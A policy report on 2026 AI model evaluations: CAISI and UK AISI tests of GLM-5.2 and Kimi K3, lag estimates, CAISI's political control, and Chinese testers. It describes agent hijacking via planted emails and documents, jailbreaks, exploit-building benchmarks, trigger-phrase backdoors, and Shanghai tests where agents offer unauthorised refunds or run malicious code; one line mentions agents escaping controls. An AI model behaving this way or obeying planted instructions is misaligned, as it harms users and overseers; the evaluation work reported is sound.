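CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. It found the model similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI did not calculate the lag, but the release dates imply about six months overall and four in cyber. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 43.8 for the older DeepSeek V4 Pro.

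CAISI made some effort to get the best performance from the Chinese model. It used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics benchmarks, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It also ran the compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve to its customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check for errors.

GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking, which had been one of the worst findings against DeepSeek in 2025. CAISI hid 31 publicly available attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on another. This design leaves a tester little room to favour its home models through the choice of attack. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight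 models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused cyber requests depended on how they were worded. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit without stating a criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored how fully the model complied with the biological questions and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

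In these security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with their filters on, as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2 without filters, since a user who downloads the model gets none. Some of the biology gap may therefore come from the American models' filters rather than from how their developers trained them. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service, which might have given different results. CAISI's summary fairly called the safeguard and security results "mixed".

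### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own service and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the American and British institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Their main benchmark was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash up to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average of the leading American models as 76.2 percent. The American models achieved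 arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

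Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the report does not name the top American models. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier, Opus 4.8 had scored 38.1 on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 had scored 40.7, and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time, had scored 57.2. Kimi K3's 32 would have looked only modestly behind the first two. The unnamed models' average of 76.2 implies that the joint test used stronger models or ran them differently. GLM-5.2's score also rose from 21.4 to 24.4 between the two reports, without explanation, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The report correctly describes Kimi K3 as "significantly below the most recent frontier", but "less than ten points behind a model that OpenAI released in April" would also have been roughly correct and would have made the gap sound smaller.

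The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They therefore based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, and gave it a wider margin of error than the others. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

The American models ran with their system-level safeguards (the filters around a model, not the refusals trained into it) turned off. This suits a capability test because a blocked request would otherwise count as a failed attack. Kimi K3 ran unmodified but was not at a disadvantage, since its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

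The joint report measures what the American models can do without filters and states that Kimi K3's safeguards did not work, but it does not measure how well the American safeguards work. Readers may still take the two findings as one comparison. The American safeguards may be strong, in which case Kimi K3 would be more useful to an ordinary criminal than a more capable American model that refuses to help. They may also have holes that the published results would not reveal. The GLM-5.2 assessment addressed this with a test that the joint report lacks, running the exploit tasks again on the public versions of the models and counting the messages sent before each model refused or its filters blocked it.

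Kimi K3's cyber scores are lower than its general scores would suggest. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in July K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by their combined benchmark scores. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, could explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot, K3's developer, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would get few examples of hacking. That fits the scores but doesn't prove the accusation, because a developer that gave little attention to cyber training would get similar results.

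### Why other estimates of the lag differ

Several others have estimated how far Chinese or open-weight models trail. The two questions largely overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. The essay *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index.

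| Estimate by | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro, all fields | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro, cyber | 5 on short tasks, at least 7 on simulated networks |
| Epoch AI | Open against closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
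| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open against closed, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open against closed, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |

Much of the spread comes from whether the benchmarks are public or private. *How far behind are open models?* measures how long open models take to match each score after a closed model first reaches it, and finds that they take almost twice as long on private benchmarks. This is probably because developers of open models train more heavily on material resembling the public tests. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low for the same reason. CAISI's estimate that V4 is eight months behind relies heavily on two non-public benchmarks, so it is in line with what people outside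 government find on private tests.

Private tests can exaggerate the gap too. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose installations may be faulty. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers. But a closed model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, so testers have to send their questions there. *How far behind are open models?* lists ARC-AGI-2 among the benchmarks where such exposure may have raised closed models' scores. CAISI called the ARC-AGI-2 tasks "uncontaminated" but explained further down the same page that third parties may have seen some of them. CAISI hasn't shown that this affected the scores, but V4 fell furthest behind Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2.

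Estimates also differ in how they count months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, just above GPT-5's 150. Counting back to GPT-5's release gives a lag of eight months. But in Epoch AI's table no American model clearly passed that level until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so counting back to the last day Kimi K2.6 would have matched the frontier gives five months. CAISI's summary of V4 uses the first method and Epoch AI the second. Epoch AI also treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better, which shortens the lag further. If it requires a strictly higher score, its average lag rises from four months to six. Yet CAISI and Epoch AI agree on the size of the gap and differ mostly in how they convert it into time. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5,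 and CAISI put V4 the same distance behind.

Cyber estimates need separate treatment because a model's lead can vary by field. The British and American cyber results support each other. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 of its own short tasks, and CAISI found the same on different benchmarks. UK AISI measured a larger gap on long simulated attacks, but treated this as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also thought its setup probably understated the open models' abilities slightly, since it had not tuned anything to them.

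Public leaderboard results change the most, and they usually show a gap in points, which readers can mistake for how far behind a model is in time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench leaderboard with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. When most leading models score close together, a few points can represent many months of progress. V4 was also within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on the mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's table. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a gap of 65 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which had recently changed its method. Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on that index by September, as American companies released new models.

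A later finding on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is also evidence that American testers do not always exaggerate the gap between Chinese and American models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Outside tests suggest both smaller and larger gaps. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, against 14 percent for its own Mythos, which would put the two almost level. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

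## Political control of the US testing centre in 2026

The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared during a struggle inside the Trump administration over who controlled CAISI. Between April and November 2026, two directors left, and White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments and later asked its senior staff to report to them informally. Congress did not vote on any of these changes. No statute defines the centre's duties or who may direct it, so officials could change both by instruction.

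### April to November

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over CAISI in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

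Chris Fall succeeded Burns. In May, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release, and that it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Later that month, the department removed the announcement from its website.

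On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave security officials a large role in testing. The Republican senator Ted Budd summarised the order in a letter to the White House (Budd 2026). The order directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capability. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Companies could voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release.

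A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The White House's statement to the Journal neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. CAISI continued testing models for the government's own use.

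Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre. Accounts of Fall's departure differ. In a letter of 13 August, Ro Khanna first states that Fall resigned and later asks why the White House "abruptly ousted" both him and Burns (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

The centre's name changed from CAISI to CAISSI because of a wider order. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in late September Trump told executive agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On 12 October CNA relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. On 8 November ABC News published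 an Associated Press story in which two former government officials described the arrangement as informal.

Cairncross then lost his job. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Trump supported firing him for lack of credentials. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of the cyber office on 23 November until the Senate could confirm a successor. If the October plan still holds, the head of the intelligence services is now one of the two people directing the civilian testers.

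### The case for moving closer to the White House

The administration has given reasons for some of these steps. White House officials wanted the May announcement removed while they finished the executive order, and they wanted publication to stop while agencies carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman described the work as "a whole-of-government effort". A White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department as the reason for the October move. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick himself had, six months earlier, invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. That would be about the time Burns lost his job.

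Security is a better argument for secrecy than coordination. Foreign intelligence services can learn what is worth stealing from a public assessment of an unreleased model, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network gives some help to people who want to repeat it. But the security argument applies at least as strongly to Chinese open-weight models, which criminals can download the same day, and CAISI continued to publish on those.

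Some people told the Associated Press that being close to the president might also help the centre, by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in the spring support the point about prominence. CAISI was formally at arm's length then, and the officials who decided what to do about Anthropic's models seem to have paid its tests little attention. A tester's independence doesn't make anyone safer if nobody consults it. Kratsios has also argued publicly for a larger budget, though in November the centre was still receiving $10 million a year.

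Critics interviewed by the Associated Press worry that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. In the full article, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice adds that treating model safety as a national-security matter favours discretion and secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. No source has produced an example of an altered finding. The danger comes from the reporting line, because the officials who would receive the results are also responsible for keeping America ahead in AI, and at least one of them has already stopped publication once.

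### Counting the public reports

If the White House were using the centre to protect American firms, the centre would probably publish harsh reports on Chinese models and few or none on American ones. The table lists the reports that CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, devoted to particular models.

| Published | Model tested | Developer's country | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
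| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | US AI Safety Institute, with UK AISI |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | United States | US AI Safety Institute, with UK AISI |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | CAISI |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | CAISI |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | CAISI |
| *9 June 2026* | *Press reports the order to stop publishing* | | |
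| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | CAISI |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | CAISI, with UK AISI |

*US AI Safety Institute*, from the EA Crux Project's online wiki, also describes the first of these joint tests. Before the June order, there were two reports on American models, both by CAISI's predecessor, and three on Chinese models, all by CAISI. After the order, there were two reports on Chinese models and none on American models.

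Both July reports were finished after the order, so neither was released simply because it was already complete when the order came. CAISI completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, the date on its cover, and NIST released it on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI released the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Both reports came out more than five weeks after the Journal's story.

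The reported halt did not stop publication on Chinese models in July. The order may never have covered foreign models, or officials may have relaxed it after complaints. The Kimi K3 report had a British co-author that could have published without American permission, but the GLM-5.2 report had none.

CAISI may have stopped publishing model assessments later. NIST's list of AI news, as of mid-November, contains none newer than that of Kimi K3, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits GLM-5.2. NIST's later finding on GLM-5.3 did reach the press and Congress. The phrase "stopped publishing its research" in the November story is too broad in any case, because in October CAISI issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on what developers should do when an AI agent escapes its controls during training or testing.

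Some findings also appear through private partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the centre and tested on about 30 leading models. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. FedScoop gives figures for the models as a group, so no particular developer looks bad.

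The count shows asymmetric publication, which began before the June order. It started between the end of 2024 and September 2025, when a new administration renamed the institute CAISI and the White House told it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. After that, every report on a particular model was about a Chinese one. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so most of its work, including that on unreleased models, never became public.

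Part of the reason is that CAISI tests closed models by agreement with their developers, who have commercial reasons to keep the results private. But CAISI could have written a report on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, without anyone's permission, and instead used it only as a reference model for DeepSeek. The White House's instruction explains that choice better, since it covered only Chinese models.

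CAISI's reports on Chinese models usually include scores for American ones, such as how often GPT-5 solves a software task. But CAISI has published no report devoted to an American model and its weaknesses. Developers sometimes publish a government tester's findings in the documents they issue with a model, but this has not filled the gap lately. Transformer found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI.

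That absence could mean that CAISI found nothing, that it found problems the developers left out, or that it gave its results only to the government. Its unpublished findings might even make American firms look good by showing how far ahead they are. The count is evidence about which results officials let the public see, but it doesn't show whether the testers themselves went easy on anyone.

### Action against American firms

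The government's treatment of its leading developers does not fit a plan to protect national champions. In June it took two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) dates the ban on global access to the day before GLM-5.2's launch on 13 June. Anthropic had released Fable, a public version with additional guardrails, only that week.

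The Commerce Department, which is responsible for both American business and CAISI, formally issued the directive. Transformer describes the real decision as the result of a contest among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor David Sacks. CAISI seems to have tested the model days beforehand, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic only after the first response. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company to restore access.

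A government trying to help its firms compete with China is unlikely to have chosen that week for the ban. Tech Times argues that GLM-5.2 had "matched or approached" American models in the cyber skills that justified the ban, and no export order could restrict it. "Matched" is too strong, because GLM-5.2 did much worse than the strongest American models in CAISI's joint cyber tests with UK AISI. Still, foreign customers who lost access to Fable could download GLM-5.2 instead.

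The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and CAISI again played only a marginal role. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was not on bad terms with the White House, so hostility to one company cannot account for both decisions. Fear of cyberattacks probably explains more. The announcement that disappeared in May had concerned Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which were not out of favour either.

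These decisions show that American firms could not count on favourable treatment from their government, and that a firm's standing with particular officials mattered. They are weaker evidence of bias in testing, because the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without publishing a CAISI assessment of them, so outsiders could not compare their danger with that of a rival American model. An American developer that is out of favour has as much reason as a Chinese developer to want the tests published.

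Some developers sided with CAISI. OpenAI called for a stronger centre in June and held talks with officials about preserving CAISI's power. This may mean that CAISI was a lenient tester, but it is at least as likely that the companies preferred civilian scientists they knew to security agencies that run secret tests and can delay a release. Analysts told the Journal that the process in the executive order could affect how companies planned their releases.

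### Pressure to find against Chinese models

Members of Congress from both parties have taken an interest in CAISI's results, mostly those on Chinese models. Khanna, a Democrat, complained in his August letter that the centre no longer published information on propaganda and censorship. He wrote that the CCP hoped to reach foreign audiences through AI models and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for the ability to produce disinformation. He also asked Lutnick to justify the June order and the removal of the testing agreements.

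His complaint has a basis. The reports on DeepSeek in 2025 and on Kimi K2 Thinking included a censorship test, and the next three did not. But the first of those three, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out on 1 May, more than a month before the reported June order, so the order cannot be the whole explanation. CAISI may have dropped the test for lack of staff or interest, or run it and not published the results. Its silence on censorship is odd for a centre supposedly eager to make Chinese models look bad, because the censorship finding was among its best supported.

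The Republican majority's main contribution is a report that two House committees published on 20 November after a joint investigation. The House Select Committee on the CCP announced the report in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The two committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, and reviewed the companies' internal evaluations. They found that cost and performance had led American companies to adopt Chinese models.

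The fifth finding in the House Homeland Security Committee's text is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible, because a developer could train a model to behave badly only when a rare phrase appears in its instructions, and a tester who did not know the phrase would probably see nothing wrong. The centre's brief includes looking for such backdoors.

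The finding is hard for testers to use, though, because a bad result would confirm the danger, while a good result would show only that the tests were ordinary. The finding also applies to any model whose training outsiders cannot inspect, including closed American ones. The committees' concern becomes testable once someone specifies what difference to look for. For instance, a tester looking for hidden political sabotage in programming could request the same program many times, change one politically sensitive detail in the request, and count the security flaws for each wording. Running the test on American models too would show how much variation is normal.

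CAISI's more favourable findings do not ease this pressure, because politicians are ready to use its results against Chinese models whether the reported gap is wide or narrow. The committees cite NIST's judgement that the latest model from Zhipu (Z.ai) was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, and conclude that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be a safe six months behind. In 2025 Lutnick used a report that DeepSeek lagged far behind to argue against foreign AI.

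*Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national-security risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. It also proposes that CISA issue alerts and that allies act together. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) republished a Chinese translation of the report with an introduction that dismisses the threats as material for lobbying the state to suppress Chinese AI.

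CAISI has never produced a substantial report that fast. Its GLM-5.2 report came out a month after the model's weights, and its assessment of Kimi K3, which took a week, was only preliminary. Three days would leave staff little time to check an alarming result before publishing it or to tune the software around a new model, and poor tuning could make the model look weaker than it is. A deadline would have one advantage, removing the choice of whether to publish, but only for Chinese models unless Congress or the department also applied it to American releases.

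In his letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", publish its research, because open findings help other researchers and developers find vulnerabilities. The request covers American as well as Chinese models, but his examples concern Chinese ones. He praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the press release, presents the request as a way to keep America's competitive edge. A senator who expects publication to help American firms may be less keen on it when a report embarrasses one of them.

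### Statute, money, a new home and private auditors

The proposal that has gone furthest, which Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI and its present duties into law. It appears to be the bill that FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* lists as H.R. 9363, sponsored by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. If it passed, an administration could no longer abolish the centre or hand its duties to another office by instruction alone, and scientists might be more willing to join.

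The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, the last step that FedScoop and Transformer report. A committee vote does not change the law, so unless the bill has since passed without either outlet reporting it, the centre's position in December still rested on instructions from the executive. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will control the next one. The bill has support in both parties, so its sponsors could reintroduce it, but they would have to start again.

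The two accounts of the bill describe duties and funding but mention neither a fixed term for the director nor a duty to publish. Without those, a president could still remove a director after four days and stop the reports. A statute would also give Congress more say over the centre, and many members want findings against China. Requiring the centre to publish its assessments of American and foreign models on the same terms would address the asymmetry in the count more directly.

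More funding is the least disputed remedy. The centre had about $15 million for 2026, from its $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The bill would provide $20 million a year, the most that House budget rules allowed. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment for that sum but then withdrew it. Kratsios told the science committee in July that better pay elsewhere makes it hard to recruit testers, and that the centre should be able to bring in experts for limited "tours of duty".

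More staff would let the centre test American and Chinese models with equal effort and repeat tests with doubtful results, but an official could still withhold the findings. Budgets can also become a means of control, since an agency whose funding is decided each year has a reason to please whoever decides it.

Other lawmakers want to move the centre. The bill calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to its own agency within the department. Some have discussed the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and might be reluctant to publish bad news about American products. Energy has supercomputers and national security experience. War and State also have expertise, but they deal with China as a rival every day, so a tester there would have more reason to overstate a foreign threat.

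The department is only part of the problem. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's duties as they stood in late November. Besides testing models, the centre must protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards. Moving the centre to another department would not remove the conflict of interest if it kept those promotional duties.

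The last proposal, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan called the Great American AI Act, would hand much of the testing to private auditors. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, authorise $100 million, and have the centre license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Some Democrats objected to a clause overriding state laws. As of July nobody had introduced the draft as a bill. According to Transformer, Congress might take up the auditing section after the November elections.

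Licensing would put at least one outside auditor inside each leading American developer. The present system does not guarantee this, since companies that invite private evaluators can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press notes. But the Commerce Department would decide who gets a licence, and it could favour auditors who are lenient with American developers. Auditors would reduce the asymmetry in publication only if the law required them to publish their findings. They would have little power over a foreign developer that posts its weights online, so the state tester would probably keep examining Chinese models itself.

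The administration is working on its own plan. Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026) reports that Clayton's group has 120 days from about the start of October to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI. Its advice is due around the end of January 2027.

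## How Chinese state-backed testers treat Chinese and American models

China has several state-backed bodies that test AI models, each for its own purpose, rather than a single counterpart to CAISI. The body that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes may not test models at all.

The China AI Safety and Development Association was launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that speaks for China in international talks and advises the government. As of June 2025, it did not appear set up to evaluate models itself. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. The association's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but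 call the exact relationship unclear.

### The bodies that do test

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the top internet regulator, has the most power over developers. A company must register a chatbot before offering it to the public, and the CAC sets safety tests for Chinese models. According to Lingua Sinica, a newsletter of the China Media Project, the CAC is directly under the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

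The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, released its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. In the latest round, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Chinese companies register to have their models assessed, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. A company that expects to do badly can stay away, so the results cannot show how bad the worst models are. CAICT also has a conflict of interest much like CAISI's inside the Commerce Department, because the ministry's job is to develop Chinese industry and CAICT has a leading role in the AI industry's national alliance.

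Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that also trains its own models. It has no regulatory power, but like CAISI and UK AISI, it tests models for risks from cyberattacks, deception and loss of control. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance does similar work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Concordia AI is a useful comparison because it is private. It calls itself an independent social enterprise, but it works closely with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state laboratory, and with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. It ran the biological and chemical tests for the laboratory's first risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). In November 2026, five of its staff and three from Z.ai published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of risk-management rules for open-weight models.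 So although Concordia is outside the government, a harsh finding could embarrass its partners.

### What the registration tests check

The CAC's tests are mostly about prohibited content. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that China cares about the same AI safety risks as the United States. Lingua Sinica objects that a substantial part of the CAC's tests applies the Party's own definition of "safety". The keyword library that Chinese rules require serves the same purpose.

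China's licensing tests don't seem to cover cyber capability. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines how Beijing might react to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. One scenario includes a stricter licence that "doesn't just check for politically unacceptable output", which implies that the present licence checks only for that. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reached a similar view of Chinese law in October 2026. According to Reuters' summary, published in The Indian Express as *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess a model's capabilities.

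A chatbot can therefore satisfy the regulator and still help a criminal. In Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, China Media Project researchers describe using a simple jailbreak, which had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, to get accurate instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. They also tested DeepSeek's own website, where the company's filters were presumably running, and the results did not reassure them. However, their prompts were in English, and Chinese regulators presumably care most about answers in Chinese.

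None of these accounts mentions a score that the CAC has published. The leading Chinese developers must register their public chatbots, yet SemiAnalysis found published safety results for very few of their models. Any detailed results from the registration tests evidently stay with the regulator and the company.

The registration tests also cannot show whether testers favor Chinese models over American ones, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. Comparisons of the two have to come from the research laboratories.

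### Ten models in Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

In February 2026 the laboratory published a new edition of its risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It lists 13 models by name, eight Chinese and five American. Ten of them went through all the tests in the table below.

In the cyber test, an AI agent attacks 32 simulated targets. Some are single machines with a known flaw, some are networks that mix vulnerable machines with secure ones, some require the agent to break into one machine to reach the next, and three are behind a firewall. The agent gets five attempts at each target, and the score is a weighted success rate from 0 to 1.

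In the voting test, the model tries to persuade other AI models to change their votes. The memory test concerns agents that record what earned them good ratings. A customer-service agent, for example, may have learned that customers like refunds and start offering unauthorised ones. Liu and colleagues gave each model 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, and counted unsafe responses. In the code test, the agent looks online for software for a task and finds a package containing malicious code. Liu and colleagues ran 371 of these cases, then repeated them with a warning that downloaded code might be unsafe.

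The memory column averages the four fields. In every column a higher figure means a more dangerous model.

| Model | Developer | Cyber score | Changed votes (%) | Unsafe after memory build-up (%) | Used malicious code (%) | Same, with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic, US | 0.335 | 77.4 | 0 | 86 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI, US | 0.280 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 84 | 21 |
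| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, US | 0.161 | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | 0.012 | 79.2 | 75 | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba, China | 0.190 | 87.5 | 72.5 | 94 | 65 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | ByteDance, China | 0.170 | 94.4 | 77.5 | 88 | 83 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai, China | 0.166 | 83.6 | 80 | 93 | 60 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax, China | 0.153 | 68.0 | 75 | 82 | 66 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance, China | 0.075 | 91.7 | 77.5 | 89 | 89 |
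| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, China | 0.063 | 71.4 | 65 | 88 | 87 |

American models have the highest figures in two columns, the cyber test and the code test without a warning. In the code test, Gemini 3 Pro's figure was barely higher than those of Grok 4 and Qwen3-max, and every model used the malicious code in more than 80 percent of cases. The gaps are wider in the cyber test, where Claude and GPT-5.2 lead and Alibaba's Qwen3-max is third. A high score in the cyber test also means that a model does the task well, so an American official would have as much reason to welcome the ranking as to worry about it.

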